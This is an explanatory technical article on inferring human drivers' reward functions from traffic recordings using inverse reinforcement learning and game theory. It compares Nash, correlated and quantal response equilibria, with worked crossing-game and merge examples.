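# Inferring drivers' rewards from traffic data without assuming equilibrium

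## Why inferring a driver's reward requires a model of the other drivers

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring the goals that would explain a person's recorded behaviour. The methods express those goals as a reward function, which gives situations and actions a numerical score, and model the person as trying to maximise that score. For a driver, the score is usually a weighted sum of progress, comfort and safety, and IRL estimates the weights. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a given reward function and finds behaviour that scores highly on it.

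Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has a fairly settled form for a person acting alone, but a driver's actions usually depend partly on what they expect other drivers to do. Inferring rewards from traffic recordings therefore requires an assumption about how drivers reason about each other. Researchers usually assume that drivers reach an equilibrium, a concept from game theory, but they disagree about whether real drivers come close to one.

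A forced merge shows why inferring a driver's reward requires some assumption about the other drivers. *INTERACTION Dataset* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2019) provides drone recordings of a highway entrance in China where three lanes narrow to two, so some drivers have to merge. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) uses 45 two-car interactions from that site. In one, both drivers speed up at first. Then the merging driver eases off a little, sees the other car slow down, and accelerates into the gap.

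The merging driver may have eased off because they put a high value on keeping clear of other cars. Or they may care about that no more than most people do, but expected the other driver not to yield. The recording consists of positions and speeds, which would look the same in both cases.

The order in which drivers change speed does not establish who was reacting to whom. *Choose Your Game Wisely* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) examined six trajectory datasets and marked the moment when each car's speed first departed from what its route would predict. In 59% of the merging interactions extracted from the INTERACTION dataset, the two drivers changed speed within 0.4 seconds of each other, so neither visibly went first. Even when one driver did change speed first, the other did not always show a measurable response.

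### The likelihood for a driver alone

The standard method was developed for a problem in which nobody else responds to the driver's choices. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks, to infer what the drivers look for in a route. They described each route ζ by a list of features f(ζ), such as the miles of interstate and the number of hard left turns, and assumed that its reward was θ·f(ζ), the sum of the features weighted by θ.

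Two things stand in the way of simply solving for θ. Many weights explain the same behaviour (if every weight is zero, every route is optimal), and people are inconsistent, so there may be no sensible θ under which all the recorded routes are the best available. Ziebart and colleagues therefore looked for a probability distribution over routes. It has to reproduce the average features f̃ of the recorded routes, and among the distributions that do, they chose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to nothing beyond those averages. In symbols:

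maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1.

Attach a multiplier θ to the feature constraint and a multiplier μ to the other, and set the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero. This gives −log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + μ = 0, and hence

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(ζ)) over all routes and makes the probabilities add up to one. The multipliers turn out to be the reward weights. Routes with equal reward are equally likely, and a route becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises.

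To fit the weights, one maximises the log-likelihood of the m recorded routes,

L(θ) = Σᵢ [θ·f(ζᵢ) − log Z(θ)].

Its gradient, averaged over the routes, is f̃ minus the model's current expected features. If the recorded drivers make fewer hard left turns than the model predicts, the weight on hard left turns goes down. The fitting stops when the recorded and expected features match. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) wrote that the most popular formulation of IRL at the time was a descendant of this method designed for settings with random events along the way.

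Moving from routes to traffic changes the features and leaves the formula alone. For the merge, Tian and colleagues used three:

- Progress: (v/v_max)², where v is the car's speed, plus the square of the fraction of the sideways move completed so far.
- Comfort: (a/a_max)², where a is acceleration. A driver who likes a smooth ride has a negative weight here.
- Safety: (min(d, d_safe)/d_safe)², summed over nearby obstacles, where d is the distance to the obstacle and d_safe a distance beyond which extra room adds nothing.

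The sum Z(θ) now runs over every path a car could physically take, and there are too many to count. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a sum over about 30 five-second candidate paths, in which the car stays in its lane or moves left or right and ends at a speed within 5 m/s of its current speed. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) also uses sampled trajectories, with the caveat that a single reward learned from many drivers is an average over them.

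### What changes with a second driver

The safety feature is the problem because the distance d over the next few seconds depends on what the other driver does, and the merging driver has to choose before finding out.

Suppose that going now reduces the merging driver's safety feature by one unit if the other car holds its speed, and leaves it unchanged if the other car yields. The expected loss is then the safety weight multiplied by the probability the merging driver assigns to the other car holding its speed. This loss is 1.6 for a driver with a safety weight of 2 who thinks the other car is 80% likely to hold its speed, and also for a driver with a weight of 4 who thinks it is 40% likely. If the two drivers agree on everything else, they will go equally often, and it will be impossible to distinguish them however many recordings of the same situation are collected.

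The general version of the problem needs a Markov game, a model in which several agents act at each step, and the next state and each agent's reward depend on all their actions. Tian and colleagues set up the merge this way, with steps of half a second and a state made up of the two cars' positions and speeds. Each driver wants a high expected total of present and future reward, with later rewards discounted, and the expectation runs over the actions of the other driver. The quantity to maximise is now a joint likelihood,

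L(θ₁, θ₂) = Σ log P(a₁, a₂ | s, θ₁, θ₂),

summed over every step of every recorded interaction, where s is the state and a₁ and a₂ are the two drivers' actions.

If the drivers choose independently at each instant, P(a₁, a₂ | s) is the product of a policy for each driver, π₁(a₁ | s) × π₂(a₂ | s). But the two policies cannot be fitted separately, because π₁ depends on how driver 1 expects driver 2 to act and so cannot be computed from θ₁ alone. Computing it also requires π₂ as driver 1 imagines it, which may in turn depend on π₁ as driver 1 imagines driver 2 imagining it, and so on. Tian and colleagues base their method on the point that the joint probability cannot be split into individual policies until the analyst specifies how each driver reasons about the other's reasoning.

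A common way to infer a driver's reward is to treat the other cars' motion as fixed. This is still a model of the other drivers, and a rather odd one, since it has each driver assume that nobody will brake for them. Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* that IRL models of driving represent other vehicles either as fixed predictions or through a utility that everyone shares, so no driver's plan depends on how self-interested others will respond. Song (2026) makes much the same criticism in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*.

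Huang and colleagues measured how ignoring other drivers' reactions affects prediction error, using 100 vehicles recorded on US Highway 101. In their main model, the surrounding cars follow their recorded paths until the gap to the car in front gets too small, then brake according to a standard car-following rule. In the comparison model, they never react. The error is the distance, after five seconds, between the driver's real position and the nearest of the model's three most probable candidates. With a separate reward for each driver, removing the reactions slightly reduced the error on the training data, from 1.57 to 1.53 metres, but slightly increased it on new scenes, from 2.07 to 2.15 metres. With one reward for all drivers, the error on new scenes rose more, from 2.68 to 3.17 metres. Their likely explanation is that some candidate manoeuvres end in a crash if nobody reacts, so the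 fitting treats a choice as reckless even if it is ordinary when the car behind can brake. Even the main model idealizes drivers, because it assumes that they foresee these reactions accurately.

The worse model fitted the training data better there, and in Khakpour and colleagues' study the models fitted almost equally well. They modelled 819 vehicles at four intersections in Washington, D.C., using the same kinds of cost in each model and varying only how the drivers' plans depend on one another. The model in which self-interested drivers anticipate each other reproduced the recorded trajectories with a mean error of 1.00 metre. The error was 1.03 metres when each driver plans against fixed predictions, and 1.05 metres when all drivers minimise a common cost. For vehicles left out of the calibration, predicted from their routes alone, the first model was more accurate than the other two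 by about 0.3 metres, on errors of between 7 and 8 metres.

The choice of model also changes the inferred rewards. Tian and colleagues used the same 30 recorded merges to infer the reward weights of the driver already in the through lane under two different assumptions. The weights leaned towards safety and comfort when they assumed that each driver reasons exactly one step about the other, but towards progress and comfort when they let the depth of reasoning differ between drivers.

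### A crossing game

A smaller example makes it possible to define the remaining terms exactly. At the all-way-stop intersections that Zhan and colleagues filmed, drivers sometimes reach the line almost together and negotiate by inching forward or even accelerating. Reduce this to two drivers who each choose, at the same moment, to stop or to go. Each driver's payoffs are:

| | The other stops | The other goes |
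|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 4 | 1 |
| **Go** | 4 + b | 0 |

The number b is the benefit of going first, which an analyst watching the crossing would like to infer. Game theorists call this kind of game chicken. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) uses such games to study yielding at uncontrolled intersections, and describes the choice of behavioural or equilibrium concept as a central challenge of the inverse problem.

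If b = 1 and a driver believes the other will stop with probability q, then stopping is worth 4q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 3q, and going is worth 5q. A best response is the action that maximises a player's expected reward, given what that player expects the others to do. The driver's best response is to go if q is above one half and to stop if q is below one half. At exactly one half, the two actions are worth the same. If b were 3, going would be worth 7q and the threshold would drop to one quarter. A driver who goes may therefore be eager, or may just be confident that the other will stop.

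Real people do not choose the better action every time. The usual way to allow for this is a precision parameter, λ, which sets how strongly choice favours the higher-valued action:

P(go) = exp(λ × value of going) / [exp(λ × value of going) + exp(λ × value of stopping)].

With b = 1 and q = 0.75, going is worth 3.75 and stopping 3.25. At λ = 0 the driver picks at random and goes half the time. The driver goes 62% of the time at λ = 1 and about 92% at λ = 5, and as λ grows further the choice approaches a best response. Tian and colleagues call λ the rationality coefficient. The formula has the same form as the maximum entropy distribution over routes, which has no λ because doubling λ would have the same effect as doubling every reward weight.

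The source of q is still unspecified. A solution concept, which is a rule for predicting behaviour in a game from the players' rewards, can supply it. The best known is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others.

At b = 1, the crossing game has two equilibria in which neither driver randomises. In each, one driver goes and the other stops. The driver who goes gets 5 and would get 4 by stopping, while the driver who stops gets 1 and would get 0 by going, so neither gains by switching. If both stop or both go, either driver could gain a point by changing only their own action, so neither outcome is an equilibrium.

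There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which the drivers randomise. A driver randomises only if stopping and going are worth the same, which requires 1 + 3q = 5q, or q = ½. Each driver then stops half the time and expects 2.5 points, and both go in a quarter of encounters. The same pair of reward functions therefore has three equilibria, in which a driver believes the other will stop with probability 1, 0 or ½. An analyst can also infer quite different values of b from the same recorded crossings, depending on the solution concept chosen.

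### What the rewards are for, and the rival answers

People who learn drivers' rewards mostly want them for prediction, planning or simulation. Song predicts whether a driver on a German highway will cut into a tight gap. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes a planner that uses learned costs to rank an automated car's possible manoeuvres, after a separate module forecasts how the other cars would react to each. Khakpour and colleagues want simulated vehicles that negotiate an intersection roughly as people do.

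In all three uses, a mistake about why a driver slowed can show up later, in a situation the recordings did not cover. If the other car in the merge now clearly yields, a driver who had slowed only because they expected no gap will merge at once, while one who puts a very high value on distance may still hang back.

Bergerson (2021), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed the methods then available and judged Nash equilibrium ill-suited to modelling human behaviour. Nash equilibrium requires each driver's expectations about the other to be correct, a demanding assumption for strangers who have only a second or two to decide. Some alternatives keep a looser form of equilibrium. In a quantal response equilibrium, players make mistakes and expect others to make them too. In a correlated equilibrium, they act as if a shared signal had advised each of them how to act. Leader–follower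 models fix in advance who moves first and who responds. Quantal level-k models limit how many steps each driver reasons about the other. Other proposals change how drivers act on their expectations, by letting them weigh risks unevenly or take the first option that seems good enough.

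## The case for assuming Nash equilibrium, and what it demands of drivers

To infer b, the benefit of going first in the crossing game, an analyst needs to know q, the probability a driver assigns to the other one stopping. Recordings don't show q, but an analyst who assumes Nash equilibrium can estimate it from how often drivers stop, because in equilibrium each driver's belief matches the other's actual behaviour. Suppose drivers at some crossing stop in a quarter of encounters, independently of one another. In equilibrium, q is then ¼, and drivers with that belief are willing to randomise only if b is 3.

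The same substitution works for whole trajectories. If each driver responds optimally to what the other did, the analyst can plug in the other car's recorded motion and fit each reward as a one-person problem. Bergerson notes that methods using Nash equilibrium commonly split the inference this way. Given the rewards, equilibrium also predicts what all the drivers will do together. A simulator needs this prediction because it has no recording of the other cars.

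In a one-shot Nash game, neither player sees the other's move before choosing, so the modeler doesn't have to decide beforehand which driver leads. This fits many real encounters, but far from all. Li and colleagues found that when two drivers' paths crossed in the INTERACTION data, both changed speed at almost the same time in 44% of cases, and one did so visibly before the other in 49%.

Drivers may also reach equilibrium without calculating anything. In his 1950 doctoral thesis, *Non-Cooperative Games*, John Nash imagined large populations of people who play the same game repeatedly and gradually learn which actions work best, without understanding the game as a whole. In the crossing game with b = 1, drivers will go more often if they notice that most others stop, and stop more often if they notice that most others go, so the share who stop drifts towards one half, the mixed equilibrium.

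Drivers do better if they can use a visible cue, such as which car comes from the right. Once nearly everyone lets that car go first, drivers are in one of the equilibria where neither driver randomises, and neither gains by breaking the custom. This account is most convincing for everyday encounters. It gives much less reason to expect equilibrium at an unfamiliar merge or in a near-collision.

Some modellers make even weaker claims. Khakpour and colleagues, for example, use Nash equilibrium as a computational tool for resolving conflicts between vehicles, and say they do not think drivers solve games.

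### Solving an inverse game

Researchers call the task of recovering rewards from equilibrium behaviour an inverse game. Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2025), in *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models*, set out the usual assumption, which is that the recorded trajectories are noisy measurements of an equilibrium. The analyst then looks for the weights θ that maximise

∏ g(xᵢ | sᵢ*(θ)),

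where xᵢ is driver i's recorded trajectory, sᵢ*(θ) is that driver's trajectory in the equilibrium for θ, and g describes the measurement noise. With Gaussian noise, this amounts to least squares. Most of this literature works with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.

In a toy example of the inference, two merging drivers each pick an approach speed, x₁ and x₂, in metres per second. Driver 1 wants to travel at d₁ and has the cost (x₁ − d₁)² + x₁x₂, where the last term grows when both cars come in fast. Driver 2 has the same kind of cost, with a desired speed d₂ that the analyst knows to be 12. The analyst observes both cars coming in at 8 and wants to infer d₁.

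1. Propose a value, say d₁ = 9.
2. Compute the equilibrium. Setting each driver's derivative to zero gives x₁ = d₁ − x₂/2 and x₂ = d₂ − x₁/2. Solved together, these give x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 10.
3. Compare with the recording. Driver 1 comes out 4 too slow and driver 2 comes out 2 too fast, so the squared error is 20.
4. Differentiate. Raising d₁ by one unit raises x₁ by 4/3 and lowers x₂ by 2/3, because driver 2 slows down for a faster driver 1.
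5. Update. Raising d₁ by 3, to 12, removes both errors.

One round is enough here because the equilibrium speeds are linear in d₁. With realistic costs, the loop has to run many times.

The loop can handle noisy or incomplete data. With clean data, the analyst could instead have calculated d₁ directly from driver 1's own condition, d₁ = x₁ + x₂/2 = 12. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes older methods that work similarly but need complete observations of every car's state and controls.

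For whole trajectories, Jain and colleagues collect all the drivers' optimality conditions into one system, F(v, θ) = 0, where v contains the trajectories and the multipliers on constraints such as lane edges. When θ changes slightly, v has to change so that F stays at zero. Hence

∂F/∂θ + (∂F/∂v)(dv/dθ) = 0,

which is a set of linear equations for dv/dθ. Step 4 therefore costs little once step 2 is done.

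If the model predicts action probabilities instead of a single trajectory, the update is much like the single-driver one. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the gradient for a Markov game with two agents. Apart from a small term that keeps the weights from growing, the gradient is again the difference between expected and recorded features, with the expectation now taken over both agents' actions.

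Khakpour and colleagues tune ten parameters for each vehicle without using derivatives. They tune one vehicle at a time and solve the whole game again for every candidate setting, using a statistical model of the error so far to choose which setting to try next. They try 28 settings per vehicle in each of two rounds, and keep a change only if it lowers the average error over all the vehicles in the scene.

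### Fixed plans and responsive ones

So far, "strategy" has been ambiguous. In an open-loop equilibrium, each driver chooses a whole trajectory at the start, and each trajectory is a best response to the others. In a feedback equilibrium, each driver chooses a rule that gives an action for every situation that might arise, and each rule must be a best response to the others from every such situation onwards.

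A merging driver may edge sideways to make the other car back off. In an open-loop equilibrium, the other car's trajectory is already fixed, so edging over cannot change it. An analyst who assumes this equilibrium has to explain the manoeuvre through the driver's reward, perhaps as an unusually strong desire to make progress. In a feedback equilibrium, the other driver's rule may be to brake when a car comes close, so edging over can benefit a driver with ordinary preferences. The one-person shortcut fails here too, because the recording shows only what the other driver did, and the merging driver also considered what the other would have done.

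Khakpour and colleagues compute feedback equilibria. Their solver first lets every vehicle drive towards its destination as if it were alone. Around those trajectories, it approximates the motion by linear equations and the costs by quadratic ones. It then works backwards from the last instant, solving all the drivers' conditions together at each step. For driver i, this yields a correction of the form

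δuᵢ = −Pᵢ δx − αᵢ,

where δx is how far all the vehicles have strayed from the expected trajectories, Pᵢ sets how strongly the driver reacts to that, and αᵢ adjusts the plan itself. The solver moves part of the way towards the corrected plans and repeats the whole procedure until they stop changing.

Khakpour and colleagues checked the result by searching for a better plan for each driver in turn while holding the other vehicles' plans fixed. In the converged solutions, 93–94% of drivers could not lower their own cost by more than 1%. When each driver had planned against fixed predictions instead, only 58–60% passed the same test.

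Feedback equilibria are hard to compute, and Jain and colleagues observe that most work uses open-loop equilibria instead. A common compromise is to re-solve the open-loop game every fraction of a second. The cars then react to surprises, but none plans its moves to influence how the others react.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, compared a feedback method with an open-loop solver over 50 simulated trials. With two agents swapping places, the average position error was nearly the same, at 0.13 and 0.12. With five cars at a highway merge, it was 11.03 for the feedback method and 16.09 for the open-loop one. The feedback method also had a map-reading neural network and a term pulling it towards a reference policy, so feedback may not explain the whole difference. Their errors for the recovered weights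 are hard to use because they report values as high as 6.51, although they define the error as one minus a cosine, which cannot exceed 1 when all the weights are positive.

### Which experiments involved human drivers

Of these inverse-game experiments from 2025 and 2026, only the one by Khakpour and colleagues fits a Nash equilibrium to human driving. Song also used human data, but with a quantal response equilibrium, and Aguirre Salazar and colleagues fitted correlated equilibria to synthetic and simulated data. In the other experiments, the "drivers" were programs that solve games.

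Sun and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot whose path crosses those of four other agents. With fewer than 100 demonstrations, the robot chose actions comparable to those of the game model that had generated the data. Sun and Murphey (2025), in *Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games*, used 50 demonstrations of five simulated agents. They first learned how each agent moves when it ignores the others, then fitted a cost for the interaction. The resulting robot kept a safer distance than one without the interaction cost. Both experiments are good tests of the algorithms, but they cannot show whether people play Nash equilibria, because the simulated agents were built to do so, at least approximately.

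Even when every driver plays an equilibrium, the data may not determine their rewards. In 1,500 trials, Jain and colleagues simulated a car that meets another at an intersection and has to infer whether it will turn left or go straight. In the trials where the other car turned left and got there first, planning around the single best-fitting goal led to a collision 17.05% of the time. (They counted a collision whenever the cars came closer than they ever did when the true goal was known.) The rate was only slightly higher, 17.83%, when the car ignored the other's motion and guessed from the goals typical of past encounters. Until the other car enters the intersection, nearly every goal explains its motion equally well, so the best-fitting one is close to arbitrary. Planning around the whole range of plausible goals reduced the rate to zero.

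In a second, simpler simulation by Jain and colleagues, a driver follows another car on a single-lane road and wants to go faster. Any desired speed above the lead car's produces the same equilibrium, so no amount of this data reveals how fast the driver wants to go.

Human data can have the same gap. Khakpour and colleagues' model includes a weight on avoiding predicted conflicts with crossing traffic. For 71% of the drivers they checked, they could move this weight in at least one direction without noticeably worsening the fit, because the recorded vehicles seldom came close enough for it to matter. But when they simulated 93 encounters in which two vehicles arrive almost together, raising the weight from 100 to 1,000 cut the share that ended in a collision from 43% to 12%. Assuming equilibrium gives the fitting problem a definite objective, but several rewards may still satisfy it equally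 well.

### Does equilibrium assume unlimited intelligence?

Bergerson objects in a review that Nash equilibrium assumes people have unrealistic cognitive abilities. This objection conflates three demands: that each driver optimises, that each has correct beliefs about the others, and that they all settle on the same equilibrium.

Optimising is easy in the crossing game, where it means comparing two numbers, but nobody does it exactly over several seconds of steering and braking. An analyst who assumes one exact equilibrium trajectory per driver treats any shortfall as measurement noise. That is a poor description of a driver who consistently misjudges gaps, since the errors will not average out. Modellers can relax the assumption a little without giving up equilibrium. Khakpour and colleagues let drivers respond to where the others were a moment ago, and the median delay they fitted was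 1.31 seconds.

Nash equilibrium demands that players have correct beliefs about each other. Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger showed in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995) that, with two players, it is enough for each to know both payoff functions, that the other is rational, and what the other believes they will do. Neither has to know that the other knows any of this, so the demand doesn't require the endless chain of "I believe that you believe" that people usually picture.

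Any action that driver 1 thinks driver 2 might choose must be a best response to driver 2's beliefs, because driver 1 knows those beliefs and driver 2's payoffs, and knows that driver 2 best-responds. The same holds with the drivers swapped. Each driver's belief about the other therefore describes a strategy, and these two strategies are best responses to each other, so they form a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium is in beliefs, so neither driver has to randomise deliberately. With b = 1, each driver may just be fifty-fifty about what the other will do.

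If each driver already knows which action the other will take, they only have to know their own payoffs and choose well. For three or more drivers, Aumann and Brandenburger's result also requires the drivers' beliefs to come from a shared starting point and to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Assuming equilibrium is therefore harder to justify at a busy intersection than in a two-car merge.

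Even unlimited reasoning would not be enough to produce equilibrium. Driver 1 can decide to go, expecting driver 2 to stop because driver 2 expects driver 1 to go, and so on through endless levels of belief about each other's beliefs. Driver 2 can reason the same way with the roles reversed, so both go. Neither has made a logical error at any level, but each was wrong about what the other would do.

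The objection that equilibrium requires unlimited intelligence is therefore misplaced, but there is a serious objection to what it requires drivers to know. Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem assumes that drivers know each other's beliefs and does not explain how they would learn them. Bergerson makes the related point that the reasoning fails when people are wrong about what others will do. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so drivers who follow a custom may reach equilibrium without meeting them.

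### What the complexity results imply

The charge also has a mathematical version. Bergerson cites a proof that finding a Nash equilibrium in three-player games is PPAD-complete, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two players in *Settling the Complexity of Two-Player Nash Equilibrium* (2006).

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, which can be found by following a path to its end. Imagine an enormous network of one-way roads where every junction has at most one road in and one road out. If you start at a junction with only a road out and keep going, you can never return to a junction you have already passed, so you must eventually reach a dead end, which corresponds to a solution. But the walk may be extremely long, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which means that a fast method for it would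 give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

These results concern the worst case as games grow, and don't imply that small games are hard to solve. Finding the equilibria for two drivers with two actions each takes a few lines of algebra. Many driving games also have a helpful structure. Geiger and Straehle (2020), in *Learning game-theoretic models of multiagent trajectories using implicit layers*, studied games in which each driver's reward is the sum of three parts: one shared by everyone (such as avoiding crashes), one that depends only on the driver's own motion, and one that depends only on the others' motion. Such games have a potential, a single function that rises by exactly as much as any driver gains from changing their own action.

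The crossing game also has a potential function. With b = 1, it equals 1 when one driver goes and the other stops, and 0 otherwise. When drivers change their actions one at a time to improve their own positions, each change increases this function until they reach an equilibrium. Geiger and Straehle's structure requires the shared part to be the same for everyone, so it has limited ability to represent a driver who minds near-misses less than the others do.

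Khakpour and colleagues' game lacks this structure, and they look only for approximate local equilibria, in which no driver gains by slightly changing their plan. Given only the routes, the solver took an average of 1.9 seconds for two vehicles, 5.2 for three and 10.4 for four.

The hardness results suggest that people do not quickly reach equilibrium in every possible game, whether through thought, practice or both. If they did, a computer could find equilibria quickly by imitating them, and there is probably no fast method that works for every game. Habit and convention may still lead drivers to equilibrium in particular situations, such as at a four-way stop.

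### When there are several equilibria

Suppose driver 1 expects the equilibrium where driver 1 goes and driver 2 stops, while driver 2 expects the one where driver 2 goes and driver 1 stops. Each driver's action is part of an equilibrium, but both go and they crash. Correct beliefs would prevent this, but neither driver can tell from the rewards alone which belief is correct.

The analyst has the same problem. Suppose that in 60 of 100 recorded crossings the car from the right goes and the other stops, and in the other 40 the reverse happens. To estimate b from these crossings, the analyst needs a single likelihood for each value of b. But at b = 1, the probability that the car from the right goes and the other stops is 1 in one equilibrium, 0 in another and ¼ in the mixed one.

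An analyst could assume that drivers use the first equilibrium 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time. That fits the data perfectly for every positive b, because both equilibria exist whenever going first has any benefit. The fit comes entirely from the assumed split, so the analyst can't tell how large b is. Another analyst could assume the mixed equilibrium, where each of the two recorded outcomes has probability b/(1 + b)². This probability is greatest at b = 1, which gives the analyst a definite estimate. But at b = 1 both cars should also go in a quarter of crossings, and that never happened in the data.

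Geiger and Straehle learn the selection rule from recordings of human drivers merging on highways. They divide the possible joint trajectories into regions according to which car goes first, so that each region contains at most one equilibrium. One neural network infers the drivers' preferences from their recent motion, and another picks out the regions they are most likely to end up in. This gives a usable prediction for each passing order, along with its probability. The method also has to fit a selection rule alongside the rewards, and the 60–40 example shows how much of the observed behavior such a rule can account for.

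In Khakpour and colleagues' model, the equilibrium the solver reaches depends on the parameters and on the starting guess, in which every vehicle drives as if alone. A different guess could produce a different passing order and different fitted weights. When given each vehicle's end point, the model reproduced the real passing order in seven of eight held-out pairs where one vehicle had to wait for a gap. This result is encouraging, but eight pairs are too few to show that drivers choose between equilibria as the solver does.

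## Equilibria that allow coordination, error or adjustment

A Nash equilibrium requires drivers to choose without error, to hold correct expectations about each other and, if they randomise, to do so independently. Several weaker concepts relax these requirements. Correlated equilibrium drops independence by letting drivers coordinate their choices through signals. Quantal response equilibrium allows errors in choice. Logit best response dynamics also drop the requirement of correct expectations, since each driver reacts, with some error, to what the other driver did last time.

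### Signals and right-of-way rules

In a correlated equilibrium, drivers behave as if a device had drawn a pair of actions from a joint distribution P and advised each driver of their own action only. P is a correlated equilibrium if nobody expects to gain by ignoring the advice. For each driver i, each action a that the device might recommend, and each alternative a′,

Σ P(a, c) [uᵢ(a, c) − uᵢ(a′, c)] ≥ 0,

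where uᵢ is driver i's payoff and the sum runs over the other driver's possible actions c.

Suppose the crossing game has b = 1 and the device picks "both stop", "only driver 1 goes" and "only driver 2 goes" with probability one third each, so it never tells both to go.

- If the advice is to go, the other driver's advice must be to stop. Going then pays 5 and stopping pays 4, so the sum is ⅓ × (5 − 4) = ⅓.
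- If the advice is to stop, the other driver is equally likely to stop or go. The sum is ⅓ × (4 − 5) + ⅓ × (1 − 0) = 0, so the driver has no reason to disobey.

Neither sum is negative, so this is a correlated equilibrium. Bergerson lists it as one for a driving game with the same payoffs. Each driver expects about 3.33 points, compared with 2.5 in the mixed Nash equilibrium and 3 if they took turns going first.

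*Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) gives a traffic light as an example of a device that coordinates drivers. A right-of-way rule, such as letting the car from the right go first, also coordinates them but needs no equipment. If each driver is on the right half the time, the rule produces "only driver 1 goes" and "only driver 2 goes" equally often.

The one-third distribution works only if a driver who is told to stop doesn't know whether the other driver was also told to stop. Someone waiting at a red light is in roughly this position, because the cross street may have a green light or all the lights may briefly be red.

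A signal can also coordinate drivers badly. If the device never tells both drivers to stop, and instead tells both to go in a third of encounters, they still gain nothing by disobeying at b = 1. A driver told to go expects 2.5 points whether they obey or not. The drivers are therefore in a correlated equilibrium, even though they average only 2 points each and keep colliding.

In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), Robert Aumann justified correlated equilibrium without requiring an actual device. If people start from the same prior beliefs, and it is common knowledge that they are all rational, their behaviour forms a correlated equilibrium. They don't need to know what the others believe, so these conditions are weaker than those for Nash equilibrium, although a shared prior is still a strong assumption for strangers. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues also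 point to simple rules for repeated play, based on regret over past choices, that lead to the set of correlated equilibria.

### Inferring rewards from correlated play

An analyst who knows how often each pair of actions occurs can turn the inequalities around and use them to limit b. In the crossing game, the inequalities for driver 1 become

P(both go) / P(only driver 1 goes) ≤ b ≤ P(only driver 2 goes) / P(both stop).

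With the one-third frequencies, b can be anything from 0 to 1. If the drivers take turns, b has no upper limit, because they never both stop. Allowing for signals therefore makes more behaviour consistent with equilibrium, but it also makes that behaviour less informative about the rewards.

One way to get a single answer is to assume that drivers have found an especially good signal. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018) studies players who follow the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff. In that equilibrium of the crossing game, the probability that both drivers stop is 1/(1 + 2b) for b between 0 and 3. If both stop in a third of encounters, b must be 1.

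Bergerson reports that this approach recovered rewards almost perfectly in two small grid-world games, with a normalised error of at most 0.0013, compared with about 0.3 for single-agent IRL. But a version that assumed Nash equilibrium did just as well. As Bergerson notes, the test data contained no noise and may have come from a learning algorithm that matched each method's assumption, so the tests could hardly show which assumption is better.

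Real recordings rarely satisfy the inequalities exactly, because people make mistakes or there are too few observations. Waugh and colleagues handle this by measuring regret, the average gain a player misses by not following a fixed rule for disobeying the advice, such as "go whenever the advice is to stop". With the one-third frequencies and b = 2, a driver who adopted that rule would gain 2 points when the other stops and lose 1 when the other goes. The regret is ⅓ × 2 − ⅓ × 1 = ⅓ of a point per encounter.

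The analyst doesn't know the reward weights, so Waugh and colleagues require the predicted behaviour to have no more regret than the recorded behaviour under every possible set of weights. They prove that this infinite set of conditions is equivalent to a finite set of linear ones, which define what they call the inverse correlated equilibrium polytope.

Many distributions satisfy these conditions, so they choose the one with the greatest entropy, as Ziebart and colleagues did for routes. It has the form

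P(outcome) ∝ exp(−Σ θ_f · r_f(outcome)),

where f runs over the rules for disobeying, r_f lists how much the rule would have changed each of the player's features in that outcome, and θ_f is a set of fitted weights. An outcome becomes less likely as its regret rises. A weighted average of the θ_f gives an estimate of what the players want.

Waugh and colleagues tested the method on an invented rush hour in which seven drivers each chose one of four routes home, giving 16,384 possible outcomes. The drivers cared mostly about travel time and slightly about fuel. The method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations. Estimating the probability of each outcome directly from its frequency did better only after about 10,000 observations.

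They then changed the game and predicted the new traffic without collecting new data. Their method beat a logistic model in all four variants. The gap was widest when they added a highway, where their prediction error was 3.09 and the logistic model's was 4.18. It was narrowest when they made fuel more important, where the errors were 3.14 and 3.50. Knowing the true distribution would have given an error of about 2.7. These are good results for so little data, but the experiment was set up so that the drivers followed an approximate correlated equilibrium.

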